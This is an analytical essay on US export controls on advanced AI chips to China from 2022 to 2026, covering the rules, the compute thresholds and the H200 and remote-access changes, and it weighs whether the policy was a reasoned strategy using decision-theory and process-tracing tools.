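# Are US chip export controls a reasoned strategy or the product of uninformed policymaking?

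## What the United States restricts, and how the rules have changed since 2022

US chip export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers export controls, introduced them in October 2022 under President Biden. It has amended them many times since, mostly to tighten them, and the latest large revision took effect on 19 November 2026 under President Trump. The controls aim to limit Chinese companies' ability to obtain the computing power, or compute, that frontier AI models need for military and civilian purposes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

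### Why AI needs so many chips

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. This takes an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a short word or part of one). Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The H100, the Nvidia chip that Meta used, performs perhaps 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so a single one would have needed around 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them and finished within months.

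This works only if the chips behave as one machine. Engineers split the model and its training text across thousands of processors, which must exchange results after each step before any of them can continue, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Memory is a bottleneck too, because a processor can work no faster than data reaches it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory layers placed beside the processor, eases that problem. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the Biden-era controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives speeds of 25 gigabytes a second for traditional memory and 3.35 terabytes a second for modern HBM, which is more than 130 times as fast.

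Regulators measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its rated peak, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations a second, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length lets regulators compare chips that do many low-precision operations with chips that do fewer high-precision ones.

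Very few companies can supply any of this. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. According to CSIS, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung held 53 and 38 per cent of the HBM market in 2023, and the American firm Micron held the remaining 9. Chip factories depend on equipment from ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Chip designers rely on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. In 2022 China was buying from nearly all of these firms. Washington could restrict those sales largely because the suppliers were so few and nearly all were in the United States or friendly countries.

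### Licences, blacklists and foreign-made goods

A licence is government permission for a controlled export. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and its regulations set out which destinations, customers and uses require a licence for each. How easily a company gets one depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS almost always refuses. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts, and for some destinations it starts from a presumption of approval. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of goods.

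The Entity List is the US trade blacklist of specific customers, and anyone who wants to send controlled goods to an organisation on it needs a licence. In November 2026, the Commerce Department added seven firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department cited the risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorised users, and licence applications for all seven firms face a presumption of denial. Megaspeed denies the allegations against it.

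Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, however, and an ordinary export control covers goods that leave the United States. BIS closes that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A product can fall under such a rule even if it contains no American parts, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains. It only has to come directly from American software or technology, or from a plant whose essential equipment is American. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, so these rules can bind TSMC.

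Specialists do not always agree on how these powers fit together. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls in Biden's National Security Council, objected that BIS had listed Megaspeed without expressly attaching a foreign direct product rule. According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), he thinks foreign-made chips could therefore still reach the company unless some other provision covers them. BIS has a separate worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the strength of his objection depends on how much that rule already covers.

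### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced chips, on supercomputers that contain them and on chipmaking equipment. It also restricted what American citizens and residents could do for China's advanced chip factories, even when they handled no American goods. A chip came under control if its TPP reached 4,800 and its links to other chips reached 600 gigabytes a second. It had to meet both tests. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of an existing chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and went on selling to China within the law. (Why officials chose those particular limits is a question for a later section.)

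A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and kept the speed limit. It added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. BIS feared that buyers would combine many small chips to match the power of the restricted ones, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19; the new limit was 5.92, for any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600. The same rule extended licence requirements to about 40 more countries, so that chips could not simply pass through them. It also covered companies anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Applications to ship to China itself faced a presumption of denial.

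In December 2024, BIS blocked sales to China of HBM2E and newer generations of HBM. According to CSIS, Chinese manufacturers had not mastered HBM2E at the time, and Huawei's best AI processors used Samsung's. New foreign direct product rules also extended the controls to chipmaking equipment made in overseas plants. Suppliers had previously been able to sell this equipment to some advanced Chinese factories as long as no Americans took part. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List on the same day.

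In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which was far more ambitious than the earlier controls. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country and divided countries into three tiers. About 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China could not buy any, and all other countries faced national ceilings. The ceiling for a typical middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also put the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Most of its requirements were to begin on 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months.

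### The H20 and the H200

The next changes applied to individual chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. Its TPP of about 2,400 and density of about 3 were well within the limits, but it had fast memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August it began issuing them, after Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales.

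The H200 was a larger step. It pairs the H100's processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800, more than three times the limit set in 2022. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers and that 25 per cent of the sales would go to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into a rule, effective 15 January 2026. The rule kept the licence requirement but changed the review policy for the H200, AMD's MI325X and anything weaker from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

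To qualify, an exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay and that the order will not divert factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to users in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must identify remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

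That last condition makes the chips subject to a tariff. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow class of imported chips, exempting those for most uses inside the United States. According to Mondaq (2026), the class includes chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory speeds close to the H200's. A chip from Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing on its way to China, and the tariff is due on entry.

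Sales since then have been smaller than the rule would allow. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its companies' dependence on American technology. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

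### The November 2026 rule

These rules governed where chips went, and none clearly covered remote access, in which a company rents the use of chips in another country's data centre instead of importing them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them, largely in South-East Asia. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that overseas rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. The newsletter ChinaTalk puts the cloud's share at two-fifths already. Both figures are estimates, but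 either one implies a large gap in the rules.

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to issue. It took effect on publication three days later. The rule mainly requires a licence for advanced chips, and servers containing them, bound for any foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.

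The threshold of twelve million is equivalent to about 760 H100s, each of which counts for 15,800. McGuire, speaking to ChinaTalk, rounded it to 800, or about 200 of the most advanced chips in Nvidia's newer Blackwell line. Meta's 2024 training run used roughly twenty times as much computing power. A Chinese company can still rent enough for research or a modest product without anyone applying for a licence, but far too little to train a frontier model.

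BIS anticipated several ways round the limit. It adds together the capacity of separate sites if a network joins them into one pool. It also counts access through an intermediary, and it interprets the limit as covering rentals to a non-Chinese customer that is training a model for a Chinese one. The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered, so a data centre in Malaysia that bought servers for local customers needs authorisation when it later turns them over to a Chinese firm. Exporters must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that if the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

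BIS will review applications case by case. It made an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, provided the company files a report. Data centres already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

In the most contentious passage, BIS asserted that its existing ban on supplying chips "for an entity" headquartered in China had always covered a data centre that rents more than half of its compute to such an entity, and it advised companies in that position to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the October 2023 text, which introduced the phrase, did not expressly cover compute sold as a service, and many companies had relied on that. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. They are also hard to reconcile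 with the bureau's own advice on cloud services.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion to China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports monthly what it shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates that exempts only deals among pre-approved companies.

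BIS tightened a January 2025 rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The rule is meant to stop Chinese designers from ordering AI chips from TSMC and passing them off as something else. It required a foundry to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled AI chip unless the designer had official approval or the foundry could show otherwise, but BIS had delayed parts of it and, by McGuire's account, had not been enforcing it. The November rule removes two of the ways to rebut the presumption when the designer comes from China, the other countries on BIS's restricted lists or the five additions. On McGuire's reading, Xiaomi, for example, now needs a licence before TSMC can make it a three-nanometre smartphone chip. The rule also affects some friendly countries. Designers with headquarters in Israel cannot qualify for automatic authorisation and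 must wait for approval.

Finally, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, removing the country tiers and the control on model parameters. The worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remains.

The new data-centre control has a large gap, as McGuire pointed out to ChinaTalk, because it does not apply inside the United States. A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips in Johor, Malaysia, can try to rent the same kind of chips in Northern Virginia. McGuire thinks the Commerce Department already has the authority to stop this and should do so immediately. WilmerHale's lawyers are less sure how far BIS's authority over rented compute extends, even abroad, because BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a bill granting that authority.

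BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, but Congress may supersede it with legislation. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry some means of tracking their location or inventory. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and, after a period of negotiation with allies, apply them to foreign toolmakers such as ASML.

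The officials who wrote these rules may have understood well how compute drives AI, or they may have misread the technology, China's capacity to replace American chips, or the record of earlier controls. A third possibility is that well-informed people with different aims, under pressure from the affected companies, compromised on rules that none of them would have chosen.

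## How to tell a reasoned policy from an uninformed one

Someone who calls the chip controls a reasoned strategy may mean any of four things: that officials had a goal and a theory of how the rules would achieve it, that the theory was reasonable given what people knew at the time, that the rules fitted the theory, or that the policy worked. A policy can pass only some of these tests. A government with a clear goal and a reasonable theory may still write a rule that doesn't cover the chips that matter most. Or it may write the right rule and fail because smuggling is easier than anyone had reason to expect.

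Few people doubt that the Biden administration had a goal. Three weeks before the first controls, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies, according to the Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024). The administration also had a theory, which the Carnegie Endowment's history of Biden's China strategy (2026) describes as the belief that superiority in advanced computing would compound over time. Carnegie calls that premise coherent but incomplete, since restrictions could gain time without strengthening the American economy.

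A coherent theory can still be a bad one if officials could have found out that it was false. Ansgar Baums argues in the Stimson Center article that Washington built its policy on "chokepoints", stages of production where a few suppliers can cut off everyone else, without testing whether such positions last. He also points to a 2023 Huawei phone made without Qualcomm's chips. The phone is evidence about whether the policy worked, but it counts against the reasoning of 2022 only if officials could have foreseen it.

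### Good decisions and good results

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions. In one, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's heart pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician went ahead. The students read one version in which the man survived and another in which he died, and rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when he survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised ratings by 0.7 points. Yet the participants whom the researchers asked agreed that outcomes should not count.

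Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

Chip controls, too, can be misjudged by their results. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, the logic "seemed airtight" in October 2022, but the bet looks shakier three years later. If the logic was sound in 2022, disappointing results since then do not make it unsound. Good luck can also make a policy look better reasoned than it was. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls, which made a rule about AI chips look far-sighted, but officials deserve credit only for what they could foresee.

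Results do have some proper uses. Baron and Hershey point out that when outsiders cannot see what a decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is a clue that the decision was bad, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead them. This applies to export controls because much of the intelligence is secret. Results can also inform later decisions of the same kind. BIS has revised its rules almost every year, so how chipmakers got around the 2022 limits is a fair test of the officials who wrote the 2023 rule, though much less so of those who wrote the first one.

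Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023) argue in *How States Think* that a state acts rationally if its decision rests on a credible theory and emerges from real deliberation, whatever the result. *What Makes a State Rational?*, Gluck's (2023) review of the book, defines a credible theory as one with realistic assumptions, a consistent causal story and supporting evidence, and deliberation as open debate in which nobody lies, silences others or withholds information.

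This standard is useful but too easy to meet. Mearsheimer and Rosato count the main schools of international relations as credible theories, including realism, which holds that states seek power at their rivals' expense. Realism would justify denying China almost anything valuable, so an official could meet the standard without knowing what a chip's link speed does. Judging the controls therefore requires examining a narrower theory about how compute drives AI and how hard American chips are to replace.

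Gluck also objects that a decision can fit a theory without having come from it. In his view, the book shows that French policy before the Second World War matched realist logic, but not that French leaders thought in realist terms. He adds that President Johnson's meetings with his advisers before escalating in Vietnam do not by themselves prove that anyone deliberated. Likewise, a chip rule that a good strategist might have written could have come about in some other way.

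### Three models of government action

In 1969 the political scientist Graham Allison set out three ways to explain what a government does. His example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba after discovering Soviet nuclear missiles there.

In the first model, unified calculation, the analyst treats the government as a single person who has one set of goals, compares the options and picks the best. On this model, Washington chose a blockade because it showed resolve while leaving Moscow time to retreat. Most people explain foreign policy this way without noticing. But a clever analyst can find a goal to suit almost any action. For example, the analyst could explain banning the H200 as a way to deny China compute, or selling it as a way to keep China dependent on American suppliers.

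Another explanation is organisational routine. Governments act through large organisations with established procedures, and leaders mostly choose among those procedures. Allison argued that when President Kennedy ordered the Navy to draw the blockade closer to Cuba, it kept its ships on the line it had already planned, up to 500 miles out. BIS has long controlled computers by setting numerical limits on their performance, so it might set a similar limit for AI chips out of habit, whether or not it suited the problem.

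Allison's remaining model is bargaining, a possibility that "rational or ignorant" leaves out. Officials share power, each sees the issue from the position he or she holds, and they may agree on something none of them intended. Suppose one department wants to ban every chip with a TPP above 3,000 and another wants to protect sales up to 9,000. They settle on 6,000, with an exemption for a product whose maker has allies in Congress. That limit would not follow from anyone's theory of AI, even if all the officials understood the chips perfectly.

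Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of Allison's models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book does not explain the crisis. For the chip controls, the main difficulty is that the models overlap. A single rule can have a calculated aim, a form that owes more to habit, and exemptions won through bargaining. It makes more sense to ask which model explains most of a given rule, and the answer may differ between the limits on chip speed and the licensing policy.

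### What each view predicts

Much of the evidence people cite in this dispute fits every view. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter from a CIA handbook for intelligence analysts, compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. Appeals to national security are similar, because officials would make them whether they had a strategy, had misread the technology or were defending a compromise. The chapter advises analysts to compare each piece of evidence with all the hypotheses at once, and to look mainly for evidence that counts against one of them.

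Five kinds of observation could separate the views on chip controls:

| Observation | Reasoned strategy | Misunderstanding | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents from before the decision | Analysis that links each limit to the goal | No such analysis, or technical errors that an engineer would have caught | Rival proposals, with a final rule that matches none of them |
| Workarounds | Officials foresaw them and had a reason to accept them or a plan to close them | They came as a surprise | Someone foresaw them, and someone else insisted on leaving them open |
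| Correction of errors | Usually quick, and aimed at the cause | Slow, or aimed at the wrong cause | Quick where nobody profits from the error, slow where a powerful company or ally does |
| Contradictions | Few, and officials can explain them | Scattered, including some that help nobody | They follow the interests of departments and companies |
| Changes of course | They follow evidence about chips or about China | They lag behind the evidence or ignore it | They follow lobbying, trade talks or changes of personnel |

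Documents from before a decision deserve the most weight, because officials who explain a rule afterwards know how it turned out. They still differ greatly in value. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing*, a guide to this kind of research, distinguishes a "hoop test", which a hypothesis must pass to survive, from a "smoking gun", which confirms a hypothesis if found but does not eliminate it if absent. Sullivan's speech is closer to a hoop test, because it would be hard to believe officials had a strategy if they had stated no goal, but a goal does not explain why they chose one limit over another. A technical memo explaining that choice would be closer to a smoking gun.

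Contradictions are harder to interpret, partly because governments change. According to Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*, the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations all used export controls, but in pursuit of very different visions. A ban in 2022 and a sale in 2026 could therefore each follow from a different theory. Contradictions within one administration are stronger evidence of uninformed policymaking. CEPA's *US Chips and China* describes how the White House justified the January 2026 chip tariff on national security grounds and, around the same time, let TSMC ship American chipmaking tools to its factories in China. That looks inconsistent, but less so because those factories make older kinds of chip.

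CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that governments in the past adjusted controls only when an adversary's behaviour changed, technology reduced the risk or a new threat appeared, and never used them as bargaining chips. That history may be too simple, but it suggests checking whether officials loosened a rule because something changed in the technology or in China, or because they made a deal. A deal would not prove ignorance, since the officials who made it may have had a different goal, and those who opposed it may have understood the chips very well.

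### A worked example

How quickly officials correct a rule is often weak evidence of whether the policy was well reasoned. The gap in the first controls that let Nvidia sell the A800 stayed open for about a year. Critics can call that slow, but new rules take time to draft, departments have to agree on them, and allies may need persuading. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, spoke of adapting the rules "at least annually", according to the Stimson Center, so a year may have been the expected interval.

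An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a delay like this should matter. Suppose the chance that a loophole takes a year to close is 60 per cent under informed policymaking and 80 per cent under uninformed policymaking. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, we multiply the starting odds of informed policymaking by 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. Even odds would become 0.75 to 1, so the probability of informed policymaking would fall from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent, which is little reason to change one's mind.

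Now suppose a researcher finds a memo, written before the rule, that predicts the loophole. Say this is 40 per cent likely if policymaking was informed and 2 per cent likely if it was not. The ratio is 20, so even odds become 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. Taking the year's delay into account as well lowers the odds only to 15 to 1, or about 94 per cent. (Multiplying the ratios treats the two pieces of evidence as independent. A critic could fairly reply that officials who foresaw the loophole had less excuse for taking a year to close it.)

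Failing to find a memo is much weaker evidence, because most government papers stay secret. If one in four such memos became public, the chance of finding one would be 10 per cent under informed policymaking and 0.5 per cent under uninformed policymaking. Finding one would be as strong evidence as before, since it would still be 20 times as likely under informed policymaking. But finding none would lower the probability of informed policymaking only from 50 per cent to about 47.

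With real documents, these percentages would be judgements that people would disagree about. Charman and Fairfield defend this style of reasoning in political science against critics who doubt it is worth the effort. One advantage is that people who disagree have to say which piece of evidence they read differently, and by how much.

"Informed policymaking" also covers both reasoned strategy and bargaining, because officials who bargain may be just as well informed as officials who follow a strategy. The calculation can be redone with reasoned strategy, misunderstanding and bargaining each starting at a probability of one third. The figures above still apply to the first two. For bargaining, this example assumes that the year's delay is 80 per cent likely, since someone may be defending the loophole, and that the memo is 40 per cent likely, since an official who lost the argument could have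 written it. After both discoveries, misunderstanding falls to about 3 per cent, while reasoned strategy stands at 42 per cent and bargaining at 56. The memo almost rules out misunderstanding, but it doesn't help distinguish the other two views because it was equally likely under both. To tell them apart, researchers would have to learn whether the loophole survived the warning because officials judged that closing it would do more harm than good, or because a department or a company insisted on keeping it.

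## The case that the controls are a reasoned strategy

The officials who designed the October 2022 rules had argued for such controls since 2019, mostly in public. They believed that AI would matter greatly for military and economic power, that better AI would need more compute, and that compute depended on chips from a few American and allied suppliers that China could not quickly replace. If so, refusing to sell those chips would set China back by some years, and the delay would be longest if the controls started early.

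### From chips to national power

According to the Carnegie Endowment's history, which draws on interviews with 33 former officials, Biden's advisers thought they were in a "decisive decade", in which breakthroughs in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology would favour whichever country made them first. They also assumed that the Chinese army would get whatever AI Chinese companies had, since that is the aim of Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion".

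Washington had already tried to keep chips from China's military while still allowing sales to Chinese companies. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds military supercomputers. The university kept using them with the help of shell companies, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which Gregory Allen wrote for CSIS days after the October 2022 rules.

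The belief that more compute gives better AI rested on an experiment. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI, some of whom later founded Anthropic, trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's error in predicting text. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by about 11 per cent, across a more than millionfold range. In May OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger model that could translate, write stories and answer trivia questions. Ben Buchanan, who became a White House adviser on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that these two results convinced him and several future colleagues that compute was central.

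These "scaling laws" were good evidence that ten times the compute would give a better predictor of text, but officials needed evidence of how useful such a predictor would be to an army, which the laws did not provide. The scaling laws also imply diminishing returns, because each further 11 per cent improvement takes ten times as much compute as the last.

Hardware was the obvious thing to control, because anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. A 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made this point, according to eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs*. Hardware also has few suppliers. Khan (2019) reported in the CSET paper *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* that three countries held over 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. The tightest bottleneck was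 photolithography, in which machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML made the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost over $100 million each. Nikon was its only competitor in the next most advanced type, immersion lithography.

Khan thought China would "very likely" fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years because it lacked engineers with the practical know-how, the machines were extremely complex, and established firms had a large advantage. He called the analysis preliminary and admitted that nobody knew how long the know-how would take to acquire. Thirteen months later, in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) reported that China's leading lithography firm was planning an immersion machine that would process less than a third as many wafers as its commercial rivals, but he warned that China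 might surprise everyone.

The National Security Council's technology staff argued for acting early because they believed that small restrictions at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Allen adds that the administration meant to keep its limits on chip speed fixed while chips elsewhere improved. If the best chips doubled in speed every two years, they would be four times as fast as those available to a country held at the 2022 limit by 2026, and eight times as fast by 2028.

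### What the officials had written beforehand

Jason Matheny ran CSET before he took a White House post overseeing technology policy. Tarun Chhabra came from CSET to lead technology policy at the National Security Council. He had co-written a 2020 CSET report on how democracies should work together on AI. Saif Khan, who wrote the two supply-chain papers, also joined the White House. Chris McGuire had directed research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress. Buchanan was an academic who had studied cyber operations.

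Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical account, stresses how many of these people had overlapped at CSET. Such a close group could easily share blind spots, but it did not decide alone. The Treasury in particular spent more than a year contesting how far the controls should go.

In the summer of 2020, Buchanan argued in the Foreign Affairs essay *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* that policymakers talked a lot about data and algorithms but neglected compute, where the United States and its allies had their biggest advantage. The compute behind leading AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Buchanan wrote that the advantage could be used by restricting either chips or the machines that make them, and he preferred restricting the machines. He warned that a ban on chips could help China's own industry in the long run by removing its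 Western competitors.

Khan's 2021 paper reached a similar conclusion in much more detail. It recommended that the United States and its allies refuse to sell China advanced chipmaking equipment, so that China would have to keep importing chips. They should then deny those chips to the army, supercomputing centres and anyone using them for surveillance, but "broadly permit" sales for peaceful commercial uses. In March 2021 the AI commission also recommended a presumption of denial for advanced chipmaking tools, according to a Reuters story in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*.

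The October 2022 rule went further than any of this by denying the best AI chips to civilian buyers too. The papers therefore show that their authors understood the supply chain and had thought about the main objection, but they do not explain the decision to ban chips in addition to machines. The government made that decision internally. By the summer of 2021, the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that settles national security policy, had approved a strategy paper from the technology staff, and an initial plan for the controls was ready by the end of the year. Outsiders cannot check how the strategy paper justified the wider ban.

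Allen plausibly argues that banning Nvidia's chips alone would have handed Chinese rivals a huge market, because Nvidia had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, by one estimate. The 2022 rule therefore also tried to cut those rivals off from American design software, foreign factories, chipmaking equipment and the components needed to build such equipment. In his view, the chip ban made sense only as part of this package. That answers Buchanan's 2020 worry as long as the other restrictions work, but if Chinese factories find a way to make good AI chips, the ban supplies them with customers.

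The equipment controls match the earlier analysis more closely. Engineers name each generation of chip manufacturing, or node, by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Khan compared four places where governments could draw the line:

| Deny equipment for chips at or below | Cost of computing with the chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm chips | Chinese equipment market affected (2021 projection) |
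|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | Less than 2 times | None |

The 16 nm line looks like the best trade-off, because it would leave China with chips that cost five times as much to use while putting only about a seventh as much business at risk as the 28 nm line. In October 2022 BIS drew its line for logic chips, the kind that do calculations, at 16 or 14 nm. This is fairly strong evidence that the choice was reasoned, since Khan had published the comparison 21 months earlier and then gone to work in the White House. But equipment makers would have liked the same line for their own reasons, so the match doesn't rule out lobbying.

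### From two generations ahead to as far as possible

After the Cold War, export controls mostly covered goods with an identifiable connection to weapons and did not aim to hold back particular countries, according to Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017 (interviewed in Schneider and Zhang 2022, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*). For chips, officials tried to keep China about two generations behind, a practice known as "n minus 2". Chhabra argues in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that this idea caught on only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no comparable rival.

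In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where McGuire had directed research, still wanted to make a two-generation lead over China in chips formal policy. Sullivan abandoned that approach eighteen months later.

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit*, Sullivan (2022) said the old "sliding scale" had required the United States to stay only "a couple of generations ahead", but that it now had to keep as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also said that sanctions on Russia had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers. He took this as proof that export controls could weaken an adversary as well as deny it particular goods.

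Wolf called the speech transformational and thought the October rule carried it out faithfully. By his account, the rule works backwards from weapons. Designing modern weapons takes powerful computers, which need advanced chips, and making those chips takes special machines and skilled people to run them. BIS restricted every stage, although most of the goods involved have civilian uses.

Taken literally, "as large of a lead as possible" would justify a total embargo. Sullivan says in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he stopped well short of that because he feared Chinese retaliation and wanted to leave ordinary commerce alone. He also needed the support of allies and companies. These reasons are sensible, but they make the doctrine hard to test, because almost any set of rules could be said to produce the largest possible lead under some list of constraints.

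### Why a fixed lead protects little

The case against "n minus 2" rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose each generation of chip is three times as fast as the last. A buyer one generation behind needs three chips to match each new one, and a buyer two generations behind needs nine. The buyer spends more on chips and electricity but can still train the same model. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials expected clusters of older chips to match clusters of advanced chips before long, especially if China was willing to ignore the cost.

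The extra cost of training a model on older chips can be small, as a comparison of two Nvidia chips shows. The A100, from 2020, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000, and the H100, from 2022, has about 15,800, or 3.2 times as much. Matching the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 would therefore take about 51,000 A100s. At 400 watts per A100 and 700 per H100, the older cluster would draw about 20 megawatts instead of 11, which would add roughly $8 million a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. At illustrative prices of $10,000 per A100 and $25,000 per H100, the older chips would cost $510 million and the newer ones $400 million, and a government that badly wanted the model would pay the difference.

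This leaves out the extra work of connecting three times as many chips, which slows training and causes more breakdowns. Still, the Institute for Progress (IFP) reached a similar answer for newer chips. It estimated that a training cluster of B30As, a weaker Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell to China, would cost only about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful cluster of Nvidia's best chips.

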